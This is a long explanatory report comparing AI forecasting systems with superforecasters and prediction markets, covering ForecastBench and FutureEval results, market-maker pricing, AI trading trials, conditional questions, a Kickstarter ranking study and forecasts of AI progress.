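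In July, a little earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the data no longer showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy between several systems and the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system led, with a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as theirs, in the same direction, 41% of the time. That does not mean there is a 41% chance that they are equal. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14.

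These results support one another less than they seem to, because every AI system is compared with the same superforecasts from 2024. If those forecasters had an unlucky month, or if the difficulty adjustment is slightly off, all the systems benefit. Testing more systems would not fix this. The organisers also choose from many entries, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. FutureEval guards against this by using separate questions to pick its bot team.

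Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no named system had done before. As recently as April, the superforecasters led on those questions with a Brier score of about 0.039, against 0.059 for the nearest AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

AI had caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions by May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them in a preliminary table that counts only those questions. That table can mislead because rankings change as more questions resolve. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but only one still did by mid-April. It would take a much larger shift to move all 17 entries back below the superforecasters.

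### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, rejects the claim that AI has matched them. Its main objection is that AI systems keep improving but are still compared with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone, seldom updated their forecasts, and faced many questions under severe time pressure. About eight people on average forecast each question, while Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 to a client's question and lets them confer.

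In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, teamwork cut untrained volunteers' penalties by about 18%. The same cut would lower the superforecasters' penalty in the January figures from about 0.085 to 0.070, restoring a lead worth about a year of AI progress at the pace that Bastani and colleagues measured. The real effect is probably smaller, because ForecastBench already takes the median of several superforecasters, which provides part of the benefit of teamwork. More frequent updating would also help people, but it would help AI systems too, since they can redo a forecast in minutes.

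Another feature of the comparison favours the humans. A commenter on *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier post about ForecastBench, pointed out that the comparison was between a single model's forecast and the median of a crowd, so only the humans benefited from pooling. The leading AI entries have since reduced this advantage by pooling forecasts too. By January, xAI was averaging eight runs of its model, and Cassi was combining several models.

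Good Judgment also objects to the questions, calling some of them "dataset questions in market clothing". A sports database can settle the one about Messi, and climate records can settle another, about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says its clients ask about newer and messier situations with little data. Developers have also had two years to study the templates and sources behind the real dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters.

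The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that dataset questions may suit AI better, so it gives more weight to the market questions. But a system can look up the current market price before answering those. In January, Cassi's system reviewed any forecast that differed sharply from the price, which improved its score by almost 0.01. Part of its accuracy on market questions may therefore come from human traders.

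The two organisations disagree less about the age of the human forecasts than their headlines suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison with human forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It planned new dataset questions and a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions answered with a range of possible values instead of a yes-or-no probability. A new round would remove the need to compare forecasts made two years apart, but Good Judgment expects little from it if the superforecasters again have to work alone and in a hurry.

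FutureEval already addresses several of these objections. Its Pros make new forecasts each season, answer the same questions as the bots and can talk to one another. When Good Judgment criticised ForecastBench, it praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and noted that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". But in the spring results, which Metaculus published in September, the Pros no longer won by a large margin. Old human forecasts are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the near tie on ForecastBench.

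FutureEval doesn't settle whether superforecaster teams still beat AI, though. Its questions all resolve within months, and it scores only the forecast that stands when a question closes, so it doesn't test how well people revise their views over a long period. Good Judgment says AI has not matched its superforecasters in work for clients, but admits the sample is small. It has proposed a public contest in which people and AI systems would update their forecasts continuously, over short and long periods, on questions that government and business decision-makers choose.

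## Do prediction markets contain information that AI lacks?

In 2025, the prices in large prediction markets contained information that even a leading AI forecaster lacked. By mid-2026, a few models scored slightly better than the prices, though most AI entries on ForecastBench still scored worse. These scores are hard to interpret because an AI can look up the price before it answers, and some of the traders who set the price are now AIs.

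### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if railway workers strike this month. A trader who thinks a strike has a 70% chance values the contract at 70 cents, so she expects to gain an average of 10 cents on each one she buys. Her buying pushes the price up until the gain disappears. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% can push the price down by paying 40 cents for "no" contracts, which pay $1 if there is no strike. The price settles when nobody with money to bet expects to gain by moving it, which is why people read 60 cents as a 60% chance. Traders who are often right end up with more money to bet, so their views affect the price more, even if nobody tracks their records.

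Traders correct a wrong price only when they expect to profit after fees. Kalshi, one of the largest prediction exchanges, charges 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract to anyone who accepts an existing offer, according to *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), so a trader who thinks the contract is worth 51 cents won't buy it. The price also estimates only the probability that the contract will pay, which depends on its exact wording. The blog Astral Codex Ten complains that some traders make their money from rules that don't match what the question seems to ask.

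### Hanson's market maker

A trader needs somebody to trade with, and in a small market there may be nobody. The economist Robin Hanson solved this problem with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to sell either side. It counts the shares it has sold of each outcome, qᵢ, and calculates

C = b · ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b)).

A buyer pays the amount the purchase adds to C. The current price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of exp(qⱼ/b) over all outcomes j, so the prices always add up to $1. The market's sponsor chooses b, and the larger b is, the more shares it takes to move the price.

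In a new yes-or-no market with b = 100, nobody has bought any shares, so C = 100 × ln(1 + 1), or $69.3, and a share of either side costs 50 cents. A trader then buys 50 "yes" shares. C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or $97.4, so she pays $28.1, about 56 cents a share, and the price of "yes" rises to 62%. If the event happens, she collects $50 and gains $21.9; otherwise she loses the $28.1.

Those two results equal 100 × ln(0.6225/0.5) and 100 × ln(0.3775/0.5). Both follow the formula for the Metaculus head-to-head score, with the new price replacing the bots' forecast and the old price replacing the Pros' forecast. The trader earns money if she improves the market's forecast and loses money if she makes it worse. Because the score is strictly proper, she expects to earn the most by moving the price to the probability she believes.

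| b | Cost of 50 "yes" shares, starting at 50% | New price | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $43.1 | 99.3% | $6.9 |
| 100 | $28.1 | 62.2% | $69.3 |
| 1,000 | $25.3 | 51.2% | $693 |

The sponsor's possible loss is a subsidy that pays traders for their information. Exchanges with thousands of markets can't easily subsidise them all, which *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives as one reason Kalshi and Polymarket use order books instead. In an order book, traders post their own offers, such as to buy 100 shares at 58 cents or to sell 200 at 61, and the exchange matches them. If there are few offers to sell, a modest purchase uses up the cheapest ones and the price jumps, much as it does when b is small.

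Thin markets are therefore cheap to manipulate. If an event has a 50% chance, pushing its price to 62% costs the manipulator about $3.1 on average when b is 100, and 31 cents when b is 10. A trader who knows the true probability can expect to earn the same amount by pushing the price back. Somebody probably will in a busy market, but few people will research a question to earn 31 cents.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) recounts that one trader reportedly used several accounts to bet more than $30 million on Trump in Polymarket's very large 2024 US presidential election market. While Kalshi and Polymarket were both taking bets, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. The trader may simply have expected Trump to win. If the bets distorted the price, they moved it only a few points away from other markets. But the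 distortion could have been larger, because traders who buy wherever the price is lowest would also have pulled the other markets up.

### How accurate are the prices?

Large prediction markets have a good record. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a long-run study of the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet small sums on elections. More than 100 days before an election, market prices were closer to the result than polls were in a large majority of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls prediction markets the most accurate source of calibrated probabilities available.

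Prices can still be wrong in predictable ways. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on both Kalshi and Polymarket tend to be too close to 50%, so events priced at 70% happen more than 70% of the time. The size of the error varies with the time left until the market resolves and the size of the trades. A forecaster who knew nothing about politics could beat such prices just by moving them further from 50%.

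Less is known about small markets, because most studies leave them out. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) started with the 1,000 most-traded Polymarket markets. Of the 679 with a usable price a week before the end, it rated 68.2% as well calibrated, meaning that the price was within 25 points of the outcome. It warns that this figure applies only to deep markets. The figure also partly measures how predictable the events were, because a price of 60% fails the test whatever happens, even if 60% was the correct probability.

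### Copying the price

If the prices in a set of markets have a Brier score of 0.10, a model that copies them gets the same respectable score without adding any information. A model that does its own research and scores 0.11 ranks lower on a leaderboard, but its forecasts may reflect information that the traders missed.

A language model that can see the market price can score well by copying it. In the original ForecastBench results, the best model saw the price and scored 0.109 on market questions, where lower is better. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) point out in *AIA Forecaster* that the price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better to repeat it. According to Good Judgment, the forecasts of a later model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

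ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the two sets of results on the benchmark's index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

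One remedy is to subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the market's on each question. If the price was 60%, the forecaster said 80% and the event happened, the forecaster gains 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Someone who copies the price always gets zero. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who work for a company that runs a forecasting benchmark, calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true average gain of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved questions, and that a gain of 0.01 requires roughly four times as many.

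### What AI adds to the price

Two analyses published in 2026 found that AI adds almost nothing to market prices. One is by Dominus, a pseudonymous user of a forecasting forum, and the other is by Vaticinus Research, whose staff build forecasting systems. Neither is well known, but both used public ForecastBench data, so anyone can check their results.

For each of the 527 ForecastBench entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus compared the entry's score with the market's score on the same questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two were significantly better. Chance would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, even if none of them had any real edge.

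Those two were the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system, which had led ForecastBench when AI reached parity with them. Cassi beat the market's score by 0.0220, and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 on 57 questions (0.0830 against 0.1003). Dominus argues that these two results need no correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis began. Tested alone, both are significant (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). The argument is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out for doing well on the same leaderboard. The superforecasters were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but 57 questions is a small sample, and significant edges in small samples are often exaggerated.

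The test compared the 442 entries with the price on the deadline, but entrants saw a price from ten days earlier, so Dominus isn't quite right to describe the entries as worse than the price they were given. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the earlier one, so an entrant who copied the price they saw would have lost. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 69 scored better than copying the earlier price would have, though Dominus didn't test how many of those leads were luck. The superforecasters saw the earlier price and beat the later one, which makes their result more impressive.

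The Vaticinus paper, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), examines whether an AI's forecast is useful to someone who already knows the market price. The test compares two simple statistical models of past outcomes, one using the price alone and the other using both the price and the AI's forecast. If the second model gives higher probabilities to what actually happened, the AI's forecast contained information that the price lacked. The paper measures the improvement as the average gain in the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, in units called nats. If the price gave the true outcome 70%, a gain of 0.09 nats would raise that to about 77%, and a gain of 0.001 nats to 70.1%.

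Adding a second input nearly always improves the fit to old data slightly, even if the input is random noise. With N questions, noise adds 1/(2N) nats on average, so the paper subtracts that amount, which is 0.01 nats for 50 questions. After this correction, the AI models added about 0.001 nats across 25 rounds of questions from July 2024 to May 2026, and newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the only round for which their forecasts are public. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, the gap between them was 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the superforecasters' advantage could be tiny or twice as large as the estimate.

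The paper's title is broader than its evidence. Most of the models received a simple prompt, sometimes with a few news articles, without the long research loop of a forecasting bot. Research systems from outside teams did somewhat better, at 0.004 nats, but that result depended on one good round. Some of the superforecasters' contribution may also have come from correcting known biases in prices, such as the pull towards 50%, rather than from knowing more about the events.

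Research from better-known groups is more favorable to AI. Alur and colleagues, who built Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, tested it on 322 busy markets about politics, economics and technology, at five dates each. It scored 0.1258, worse than the market's 0.1106 (lower is better). An average weighted about two thirds toward the market price and one third toward the AI's forecast scored 0.106, better than either alone, because each contained some information that the other lacked.

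On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI did better than the market price. It scored 0.085 without seeing the price and 0.075 when it could see it, while the price scored 0.096 (lower is better). When the price was combined with the AI forecasts that had used it, the best mixture gave the price only 14% of the weight, perhaps partly because those forecasts already took it into account. With so few questions, the best weight could be anywhere from 0 to 58%. Some of the prices are actually forecasts from Metaculus, where nobody bets, so they are easier to beat than prices on a busy exchange. The superforecasters scored 0.074 on the same questions. This supports Dominus's finding that they beat the market, but both results come from the same 2024 forecasts, so it isn't independent evidence.

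Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models 3,000 old Polymarket questions without search tools or market prices. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216. The study doesn't compare the models with market prices, but it suggests that even strong models can predict little about the outcomes without current information.

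The best result for AI so far comes from Gu and colleagues, who analysed 94,453 forecasts by 18 leading models on Kalshi and Polymarket questions. Their study builds on work for Prophet Arena, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with market prices. One of the researchers works for Kalshi. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored better than the market by a small but statistically significant margin, between 0.003 and 0.008. By luck alone, fewer than one of the 18 models would be expected to do this, though models that share errors can also get lucky together. Two of the three models came out too late for most or all of the Vaticinus data, so they may have been among the first general models to improve on busy markets. A smaller study would not have detected their margin.

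### The Federal Reserve

Decisions by the US Federal Reserve are a demanding test because traders bet huge sums on interest rates. In July 2026 the Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters had predicted decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's account, the AI did about as well as the market. Before the April 2026 meeting, the AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A system that relies on market prices will usually perform about as well as the market, so the result shows little about how well the AI could forecast without them.

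Good Judgment says its superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, but one success of this kind is weak evidence. Even if the market's prices are exactly right, a forecaster who rounds 92% up to 100% will beat them 92% of the time. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarises stronger evidence from an earlier Financial Times analysis, which found the superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025.

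That period still contains only about 16 scheduled meetings. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that Good Judgment had just 25 recent meetings, across four central banks, on which to compare its forecasts with Polymarket's. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reports on a study in which Kalshi beat professional forecasters. The two findings can both be true. If a perfect record means that the market's favourite always won, a market that gave the correct outcome a 92% chance and a superforecaster who gave it 100% would both have one.

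### Can AI make money from what it knows?

If an AI knows something that the market doesn't, it should be able to profit by trading. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six leading models each started with $10,000 of real money and traded on Kalshi from January to March 2026. After 57 days, each had lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models also traded on Polymarket for the last four weeks, where they lost 1.1% on average. They had to choose from 29 types of market on Kalshi but could search freely on Polymarket, which may explain part of the difference.

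The models could have lost this money even if their forecasts were more accurate than the market prices. Suppose three contracts each cost 50 cents, and a forecaster gives the first two events a 52% chance and the third an 80% chance. Only the third event happens. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.194, much better than the market's 0.25, but someone who bought one share of each contract would lose 50 cents overall. Buying one share for each percentage point between the forecast and the price (2, 2 and 30 shares) would have made $13.

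Gu and colleagues prove that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can reliably turn that accuracy into profit only by matching the bets to the score in this way. For the Brier score, the right number of shares is proportional to the gap between the forecast p and the price q. Buying 2(p − q) shares, where a negative number means betting on "no", earns

(market's penalty − forecaster's penalty) + (p − q)²

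before fees and any effect of the trade on the price. The last term is never negative, so a forecaster can make money without being more accurate than the market. Suppose the price is 50%, the true chance is 60% and the forecaster says 90%. The forecast is further from the truth than the price, but buying "yes" at 50 cents still gains 10 cents a share on average. In a simulation with past prices, one version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market and still earned 16.8%.

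Gu and colleagues also let a Gemini 3 agent trade with $200 of real money on Kalshi for 26 days. It finished with $360.67, after $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, its return falls from 80% to 24%. The trial shows that this strategy can make a profit despite real fees and gaps between buying and selling prices, but it is too small to show that the agent would keep making one.

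The founder of an AI forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that, so if the story is true, luck is an unlikely explanation unless tens of thousands of people tried. But founders whose bots lost everything rarely speak at conferences, and nobody has published the account's records. A bot can also make profits like these without beating the average price, by checking hundreds of markets a week and betting only where traders have been careless. The founder said he couldn't do it again, because his bot had already made the easiest profits and rival bots were competing for the rest.

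### When bots set the price

Each of those profitable trades pushed a price towards the bot's forecast. As more bots trade, prices contain more of the information AI has and become harder for any AI to beat. In a few years, an AI that only ties with the market may still have a lot of information, most of which other AIs have already traded into the price. Comparing an AI with the market also stops being a comparison between AI and people, because bots help set the prices.

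AI traders already operate on a large scale in other markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency market in which 3,505 accounts, all run by the same model, Qwen3-235B, traded their owners' money for 21 days. The owners could give their agents different instructions, so the accounts did not all behave alike. But a price set by thousands of such accounts could still reflect something closer to one opinion than to thousands of independent ones.

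Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In Li and colleagues' study, the models' penalties on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.62 for the later events. The earlier formula uses a slightly different correlation, one that also accounts for the direction of each error. If that correlation were about 0.6, a thousand bots would be worth only 1.7 independent forecasters. Bots with different tools and sources might do better.

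Bots can distort a market's price when they do their own research and make the same mistake. A bot that simply trusts the price does little harm, because it has no reason to trade. But if several bots misread the same news story and push a contract from 50 to 70 cents, the price looks like the agreement of a large crowd. A person who knows better can then buy "no" shares worth 50 cents for 30, and the potential profit grows with the size of the bots' mistake. To correct the price, though, someone has to notice the mistake and have enough money to move the price back. Astral Codex Ten expects that if bots keep improving, skilled people will no longer be able to make a steady living from prediction markets. Some of the people who would have noticed such a mistake would then leave.

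## On which questions do people keep an advantage?

People are most likely to keep an advantage on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. But the test that showed this is about a year old, and AI has improved a lot since. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the Pros' lead over the best bots is small enough to be due to luck, and the bots may be slightly ahead when the answer is a number. In a contest to pick successful business ventures, several AI models beat both trained investors and a crowd of managers. Forecasters often say that people do better when events are unprecedented, data is scarce, the forecast covers a long period or they have private knowledge, but there is little direct evidence for this. People and AI have both been bad at forecasting AI progress.

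### Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric questions

FutureEval, the Metaculus contest between Pros and bots, uses three question formats. Forecasters give a single probability for a yes-or-no question. For a multiple-choice question, such as where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, they give a probability for each option. For a numeric question, such as the average US petrol price in April, they submit a curve that spreads 100% probability across the possible values. The higher the curve is at the true value, the better the score.

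Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the bot team's score against the Pros in each format. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Format | Questions, spring 2026 | Bot team's score, April–June 2025 | Bot team's score, spring 2026 | Rough margin of error, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.51 | ±4.5 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.02 | ±14 |
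| Numeric | 27 | −23.2 | +3.47 | ±7 |

All three spring results are compatible with no difference between the teams. The gap between the numeric and yes-or-no scores, about 6 points, is also within its margin of error of about 8 points. The margins of error assume that scores vary as much within each format as they did overall, with a standard deviation of about 18 points.

A single mistake can matter a lot in samples this small. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, mentions a bot that lost 80 points on one question because of a bug in its handling of units. Spread over 27 questions, that is 3 points each, nearly as much as the bots' whole lead on numeric questions. (Pooling with nine other bots would dilute such a mistake.)

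The multiple-choice result rests on nine questions, but it is a little more persuasive because multiple choice was also the bots' worst format in the first two quarters of 2025. If the three formats were equally hard for bots, there would be about a one in nine chance of the same format coming last all three times.

The bots' lead on numeric questions may come partly from how forecasters enter their answers. Bots submit a probability curve through a program, while people have to draw one by clicking on a screen. Some bot makers exploited this on questions whose answers had to be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Their bots put spikes on the whole numbers and nothing in between, which raised their scores without making them any better at predicting the answer. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

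*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* found that language models' accuracy on prediction-market questions also varied widely with a question's topic and wording. Giving the models news improved accuracy overall but led to new mistakes. They sometimes gave too much weight to the latest story or to a rumour, or replaced the question's definition of an event with a looser one. Bot makers in the Metaculus review report a similar problem, in which a bot treats an open question as already resolved and submits a forecast close to 0% or 100%.

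Good Judgment says that its superforecasters are better than AI models at not overreacting to dramatic news. It cites a case where they barely changed their forecasts before a Federal Reserve decision and turned out to be right. One case can't establish a general advantage, but the models' known mistakes make the claim plausible.

### Conditional questions

Suppose dockworkers have a 30% chance of going on strike. A retailer has a 60% chance of missing its sales target if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. A forecaster asked how likely the retailer is to miss its target if there is a strike should say 60%, but could easily get it wrong. A forecaster who ignores the condition will say 32% (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2). One who gives the chance of both a strike and a missed target will say 18% (0.3 × 0.6). If the strike goes ahead, the first mistake adds 0.078 to the expected Brier penalty and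 the second adds 0.176, which is more than a decent forecaster's whole score.

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what conditional questions meant. Researchers told Alexander that they expected gradual rather than sudden improvement. As of November 2026, they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but they would not guess how it compared with an average smart person.

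This is weak evidence for a human advantage. Alexander's account is second-hand and includes no scores, and the researchers' view of current systems is an informed guess. Bots nearly caught up with the Pros on ordinary questions between mid-2025 and spring 2026, so a result from late 2025 may already be out of date. The institute was working on a new benchmark that should give a better answer within months. Several companies sell conditional forecasts made by AI, but nobody has shown that these are as good as the companies' ordinary forecasts.

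Conditional forecasts are slow to test because researchers can score them only if the condition comes true. If each of 100 questions depends on an event with a 20% chance, researchers will be able to score only about 20. Those 20 may also come from an unusual set of circumstances. For example, if the forecasts depend on strikes going ahead, and most of the strikes that do are in one bad winter, the test mainly measures how well forecasters understood that winter.

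Conditional forecasts are worth the effort because decisions usually depend on them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would make it more or less likely. A forecast of what will happen if the government adopts the policy helps more, though it still isn't a forecast of what the policy will cause.

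### Picking successful ventures

Investors are paid to judge new businesses, and many scholars of strategy expected AI to lack this skill. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested this skill on 30 US technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter. All 30 had launched after the models' training cutoffs. The researchers collected every forecast between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the fundraising was still under way, and published them before anyone knew the results.

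Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which described each project's product, team and risks but left out its name and how much it had raised so far. Each of 19 AI models predicted which project in every pair would raise more money. The models compared each pair twice, once in each order, in case they favoured whichever project came first. This made 870 comparisons per model (30 × 29). The researchers then ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won.

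The human rankings came from a crowd of 346 managers and from three investors with MBA training. Each manager made three comparisons, and the crowd's answers were combined into one ranking. Each investor ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology. The investors received $400, and the most accurate received another $400.

The table shows how closely each ranking matched the projects' actual order by final amount raised, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows the total raised by the five projects a forecaster picked as the top five, as a share of the total raised by the actual top five.

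| Forecaster | Correlation with the outcome | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Average of the 19 AI models | 0.51 | | |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The average model did slightly better than the best investor, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the best of 19 models after seeing the results. But with only 30 projects, the comparisons are imprecise. The best model's lead over the crowd is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), while its lead over the best investor just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Three investors are also too few to represent the profession. In a repeat with 26 other projects, the models' correlations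 were slightly lower, but no people took part, so it can't show how people would have compared.

The managers' ranking was a weak test of what a crowd can do. The 346 managers made 1,038 comparisons in total, only slightly more than a single AI model made, so most of the 870 match-ups had only one human judge. No manager saw more than six projects. If every manager had judged every pair, the ranking would have contained less random error, though any errors the managers shared would have remained.

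Yet the crowd was very good at finding the biggest successes. It mostly erred in ordering the mediocre projects, which lowers the correlation but costs an investor little. The best investor ranked the projects more accurately overall but left some of the largest successes out of the top five. The top-five score depends on very few projects, though. The most successful one raised $481,926, about 41% of the top-five total, so anyone who left it out could score at most 59%. The crowd's 85% is encouraging, but it could easily have been much lower with a different set of projects.

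People and AI read the same summary, so the contest compared how well they judge a written description. An investor would normally also meet the founders, try the product and ask others in the industry. Csaszar and colleagues expect that as AI forecasts become common, the advantage will go to whoever can give the AI better information.

### New events, thin data, long horizons and private knowledge

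People and AI both have to forecast from past evidence. When an event is unprecedented, a forecaster has to work out which past events resemble it and where the resemblance fails, and people may do this better than AI. In support of a lasting role for people, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes Hatch, the company's chief executive, who told the *New York Times* that when data is sparse and the situation is changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". But people are backward-looking in the same sense, so this doesn't show that they have an advantage.

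There is an argument that people keep an advantage on novel events, but no direct evidence. AI ranked the Kickstarter projects well even though they were new to every model. However, the projects weren't very unusual, since thousands of earlier campaigns had sold gadgets to the same sort of customer. Csaszar and colleagues accept that AI might do worse on a new kind of business in a new industry, where success depends on working out causes that no past example reveals. FutureEval includes some questions with little precedent, such as whether the US government would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but Metaculus reports scores by question format, not by novelty.

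On ForecastBench, AI caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions before it did on market questions, which is some evidence that people do better against AI where data is thin. But the human lead on market questions lasted only a few months longer, and AI closed it with the help of market prices. De Neufville's change of mind about social and political questions is another reason to doubt that people will keep a lead on messy subjects.

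There is little evidence on whether people or AI systems make better long-range forecasts. FutureEval's questions resolve within months, and Good Judgment notes that many of ForecastBench's longer-range questions are still open. If people and AI systems made five-year forecasts today, researchers could not score them until late 2031, and by then the AI systems would be obsolete. People might do better because they think more carefully about slow changes and rare disruptions, or AI might do better because it can work through more scenarios.

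The argument for private or local knowledge is much stronger. A shop manager may know that a supplier has stopped answering the phone, and a bot can't find this out if nobody has written it down. Public forecasting contests hardly measure this advantage, because their questions are mostly about public events, and the Kickstarter study removed it on purpose. It is an advantage in information, though, and not necessarily in judgment. The manager has to know about the supplier and realise that it matters, but once the manager tells the bot, the bot may be just as good at estimating whether the delivery will arrive.

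### Forecasting AI itself

AI progress is the clearest example of a subject that people and AI both forecast badly. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September AI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

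Earlier forecasts also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risk of various catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. They also made shorter-term forecasts, which the institute compared with outcomes in a 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute now runs LEAP, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and others. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several LEAP forecasts with what happened.

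| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like a Millennium Problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most LEAP forecasters | AI can do tasks that take a person 3 hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
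| Most LEAP forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | No large effects on GDP or employment by now | None so far |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd has argued since early 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, so he has a stake in showing that others were too cautious. But he also reports his own failed forecasts, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

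When an event given a 5% chance happens, that alone proves little, because one in twenty such events should happen. It is still ten-to-one evidence in favour of a forecaster who said 50% over one who said 5%. The low estimate was not absurd when people made it, though. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best AI system solved six or seven of ten research problems in the second round of a test called First Proof. By October, the best score in another round was nine out of ten (First Proof, 2026). But the problems in that round had known solutions of at most 12 pages, while mathematicians had failed to solve the Millennium Problems for decades.

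The more serious problem is that so many forecasts missed in the same direction. Some of these misses share a cause, so they shouldn't all count as separate failures. Todd notes that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 many forecasters, himself included, expected a pace between the old and the new. If the faster pace continued, these forecasters would underestimate test scores, task lengths and revenue all at once. That expectation can't explain the tournament's error, because those forecasts date from 2022.

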